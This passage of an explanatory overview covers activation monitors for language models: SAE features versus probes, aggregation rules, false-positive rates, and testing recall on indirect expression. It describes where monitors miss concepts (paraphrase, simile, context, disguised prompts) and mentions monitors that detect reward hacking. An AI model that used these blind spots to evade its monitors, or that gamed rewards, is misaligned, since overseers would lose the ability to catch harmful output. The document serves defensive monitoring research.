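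Most of the difference in size comes from the number of inputs. The raw activations of ten layers have 25,600 entries per token, compared with 1,500 SAE features. The comparison did not include raw activations compressed to 1,500 numbers, so the reduction in size may not depend on using an SAE. With SAE features, though, someone can look up what each input responds to.

### When no single token carries the concept

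A monitor that has to judge a whole text must also decide how to combine the tokens. Suppose a heat feature fires strongly on the word "boiling", while a description of a kitchen activates it weakly on many words (invented numbers):

| Text | Tokens | Feature activation | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text with "boiling" | 40 | 8 on one token | 8 | 0.2 |
| Long text with "boiling" | 400 | 8 on one token | 8 | 0.02 |
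| Hot kitchen described through context | 40 | 1 on 20 tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated text | 40 | 3 on one token | 3 | 0.08 |

A threshold of 4 on the maximum catches both texts with "boiling" but misses the kitchen text. A threshold of 0.15 on the average catches the kitchen text and the short "boiling" text but misses the long one. A monitor could use both thresholds, or split long texts into short sections and average within each.

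The maximum may work better than this example suggests. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored tokens along concept directions instead of using SAE features. Many tokens in a passage about joy scored no higher than tokens in unrelated texts, but a few, which the researchers call SuperActivators, scored much higher.

A detector that flagged a text if it contained such a token did better than detectors that averaged the tokens or read only the last one. On a dataset of emotions, its F1 score was 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the average and 0.21 for the last token. On another text dataset, the scores were 0.64, 0.51 and 0.42. Counting tokens beyond the strongest 5% to 10% made detection worse.

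Goldberg and colleagues explain this by how attention moves information between tokens. Let s_i be the score of token i for a concept. An attention head that specialises in the concept updates the score as follows:

new s_i = s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j, where α_ij is proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j)

The weights α_ij add up to 1 for each token i, and λ and γ set the strength of the effect. A token that already scores high gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so its score rises more.

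With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, one update changes the scores of ten tokens from 2, 1 and eight zeros to about 2.97, 1.57 and eight scores of 0.30. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 1 to 1.39, and the gap between the second token and the rest grows from 1 to 1.27. Over several layers, the strongest tokens therefore move away from the others. Over enough layers, attention would concentrate on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high-scoring ones would fade, but in real models the strong tokens appear before that happens.

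This gives some reason to expect that a concept spread over a sentence will produce a few strong tokens. But the mechanism amplifies existing differences, so it doesn't guarantee a strong token when no word in the sentence suggests the concept. An F1 score of 0.45 is also still low.

### Averaging before the SAE chooses its features

Another weakness of averaging feature activations is that a feature that is off on every token has an average of zero. *Chunk-level SAEs* avoid this by averaging the model's activations over a passage, then applying the SAE to that average.

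Suppose an SAE can keep only two features active at a time. On each of 64 tokens, two features for that particular word score 5 and 4, while a feature for the general meaning scores 1. The general feature is therefore never active. Now average the activations over all 64 tokens. If every word is different, the scores of the word features fall to 5/64 and 4/64, or less than 0.1, while the general feature still scores 1 and becomes the strongest. (This ignores the encoder's constant offsets.)

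In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B, with passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average activation of a passage. Another, Cross-Chunk, is trained to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage, so features that carry over between passages are more useful to it than features for particular words. All the SAEs had 65,536 features and the same training text.

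One of their tests comes close to measuring recall on indirect expression. They chose one feature from each SAE for backtracking (abandoning a plan and trying another) and fixed its threshold. They then tested these features on passages rewritten to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of these passages, while the features from two SAEs trained on single tokens each detected less than 5%.

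A single feature can therefore detect a meaning without its usual words if the SAE learns from longer passages. The Mean-Chunk feature also responded little to passages that kept the cue words but no longer contained any backtracking. On the original passages, though, one of the token-level SAEs had the highest recall across the five kinds of reasoning tested, so a test with ordinary wording would have favoured a feature that fails when the wording changes.

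A second test measured how well the SAEs could match two passages from the same document that shared few words. Cross-Chunk placed the right passage among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. This suggests that Cross-Chunk's features depend less on wording, although two passages from one document are rarely paraphrases of each other.

Chunk-level SAEs could miss a single dangerous sentence, because it contributes only a small part of the average over a 512-token passage. Shorter passages would help, but they would contain less of the context the method is supposed to use. Wang and colleagues tested reasoning, retrieval and scientific topics, so it's unclear whether the gain extends to similes or veiled requests.

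### Matching the rule to the failure

Different rules for combining features suit different failures. The five features from the first section, with the same invented contributions, show why:

| Case | A, B, C, D, E | Any feature above 4 | Sum above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct expression | 8, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Flag | Flag |
| Dispersal | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | No flag | Flag |
| Substitution | 1, 8, 1, 0, 0 | Flag | Flag |
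| Silence | 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | No flag | No flag |

The sum catches everything that the "any feature" rule catches, as well as concepts spread across several features. But it also adds up stray activations. A clean text with an activation of 1.1 on each of the five features would have a sum of 5.5 and cause a false flag, although no single feature is near 4.

A real monitor would use a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the training examples. If those examples express the concept only directly, training might give feature A a weight of 1, B and C a weight of 0.1, and the others 0. The text with substitution would then score only 1.9. An "any feature" rule avoids this problem if someone has read the feature labels and put B on the list, so it is a reasonable way to catch substitution when the features are known but labelled examples are scarce.

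Weighted sums can also be fairly easy to inspect. The forum post *making linear probes interpretable* describes a probe that used 82 of about 16,000 features and was 88.5% accurate on validation data. The direction it detects is a weighted average of those 82 features' directions, so reading their labels can show what the probe responds to, although some labels, such as "Blas and laser", don't help.

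Neither rule works for silence, because the features carry almost no signal to combine. A linear probe on the whole activation may still find the concept if the model has inferred it. If not, the monitor would need to read another layer or token, or pass the text to a separate model.

### What fifty features cost in false flags

An "any feature" rule flags more clean texts as the list of features grows. Suppose a monitor uses 50 features, and each fires on 0.1% of clean texts, independently of the others. The chance that none fires on a clean text is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, so the monitor flags about 4.9% of clean texts.

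If one text in 1,000 contains the concept and recall is 90%, a million texts give these results:

| | Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the concept | 1,000 | 900 |
| Without the concept | 999,000 | About 48,700 |

Only about 2% of the flags are correct. A single feature with the same false-positive rate and 30% recall would produce 300 correct flags and 999 false ones, so 23% of its flags would be correct. The group finds three times as many cases but produces almost 50 times as many false flags.

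Real features are not independent. If all 50 fired on the same clean texts, the monitor would flag only 0.1% of them, so the true rate is between 0.1% and 5%. Similar features, such as several for weapons, probably overlap a lot, but they also add less recall.

Text length has a similar effect. If a feature fires by mistake on 0.1% of tokens instead of 0.1% of texts, and these errors are independent across tokens, it will fire at least once in 39% of clean 500-token texts. A monitor that uses the maximum over all tokens therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one that uses a single token.

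Requiring two features to fire greatly reduces false positives. With 50 independent features, only about 0.12% of clean texts would activate two or more. But the monitor would miss any text in which only one feature represents the concept, which often happens with substitution.

Aswal and Hudelot found a milder version of this trade-off with their 134 features. Their test is relevant here because GPT-4.1 had rewritten the prompts as disguised, indirect questions. Flagging a prompt when any feature fired strongly also flagged most of the harmless ones. Other rules did better:

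| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight firings in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least eight features on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| At least ten firings in the prompt, with the same thresholds | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, a safety classifier that reads the text | 39.2% | 0% |

The researchers kept only harmful prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from the model, and they reported the best settings for each rule. They gave no results for the direct versions of the prompts, so we can't tell how much the disguise reduced recall. Even the best feature rule would be unusable alone on real traffic, because a false-positive rate of 21.6% means flagging more than a fifth of harmless messages.

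A service can tolerate more false flags if a better classifier checks them. In the example with 50 features, this classifier would check only about 5% of the texts. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, 855 correct and 487 false flags would remain, so about 64% would be correct. The first monitor's recall would still matter most, because the second classifier cannot recover texts that the first monitor misses.

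### Testing each form of expression separately

A single figure for recall can hide poor performance on indirect expression. Suppose a monitor has the following recall (invented numbers):

| Form | Recall |
|---|---|
| Direct | 98% |
| Paraphrase | 85% |
| Simile | 60% |
| Context | 30% |
| World knowledge | 27% |

If all five forms are equally common in the test set, overall recall is 60%. If 80% of the texts are direct and each of the other four forms makes up 5%, the same monitor's overall recall is 88.5%. A useful evaluation would therefore include the recall for each form.

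It would need enough texts for each form. A measured recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 similes and about 19 points with 25. Measuring the false-positive rate takes far more texts, because at a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 clean texts would produce only about ten false flags.

The clean texts should include difficult ones. Good examples are Wang and colleagues' passages that contain cue words but no backtracking, and matched controls such as "The water is like glass".

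The researchers should set the threshold on separate clean texts and keep it fixed for all five forms. Otherwise they could lower it for the difficult forms without counting the extra false flags on ordinary text.

They should also train two versions of each monitor. The first would train only on direct expression, to show how far it generalises from that alone. The second would train on four forms and be tested on the fifth. If, for example, recall on similes rises from 20% to 70% after paraphrases, context and world knowledge are added to the training data, then more varied examples are a good remedy even for forms left out of training. All versions of a scene should go in either the training set or the test set, so that the monitor can't succeed by memorising the scene.

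Monitors need a separate test on long texts, which could place the same indirect sentence alone, in a paragraph and in a document of several pages. This would show whether averaging over tokens loses the signal and whether taking the maximum raises too many false flags.

### What developers use

Most monitors that developers have described publicly use probes on raw activations. Mallagundla and Patel cite Constitutional Classifiers++, an Anthropic system that uses a probe as a low-compute first check before a larger classifier. They also cite work by Goodfire from September 2026 that uses activation monitors to detect reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Smith and colleagues also expected linear probes to be useful for monitoring frontier models with little compute.

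Laboratories also use interpretability to examine a model before release, and describe some of the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) is an overview of such methods, loosely based on a list that follows the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It starts with linear probes, and says that attempts to use features for practical tasks such as lie detection have generally failed to beat simpler methods. As an outside commentator's summary, it can't show how often laboratories read a single feature or a group.

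Goodfire's advice has become more cautious since the Rakuten project. According to Mallagundla and Patel, Goodfire published a guide in September 2026 that recommends against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance. Peng and colleagues independently reached much the same view. Rakuten's four kinds of personal data were known in advance, so the approach Goodfire used there seems to go against this advice. TopicScope's topics were also known in advance, and its results partly support the advice, since the SAE made the detectors smaller but not more accurate.

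The Rakuten result is a reason to treat this as a default rather than a rule. When the training data differ greatly from real traffic, it is worth training one probe on raw activations and another on SAE features, then comparing them on a small sample of real messages, including indirect ones.
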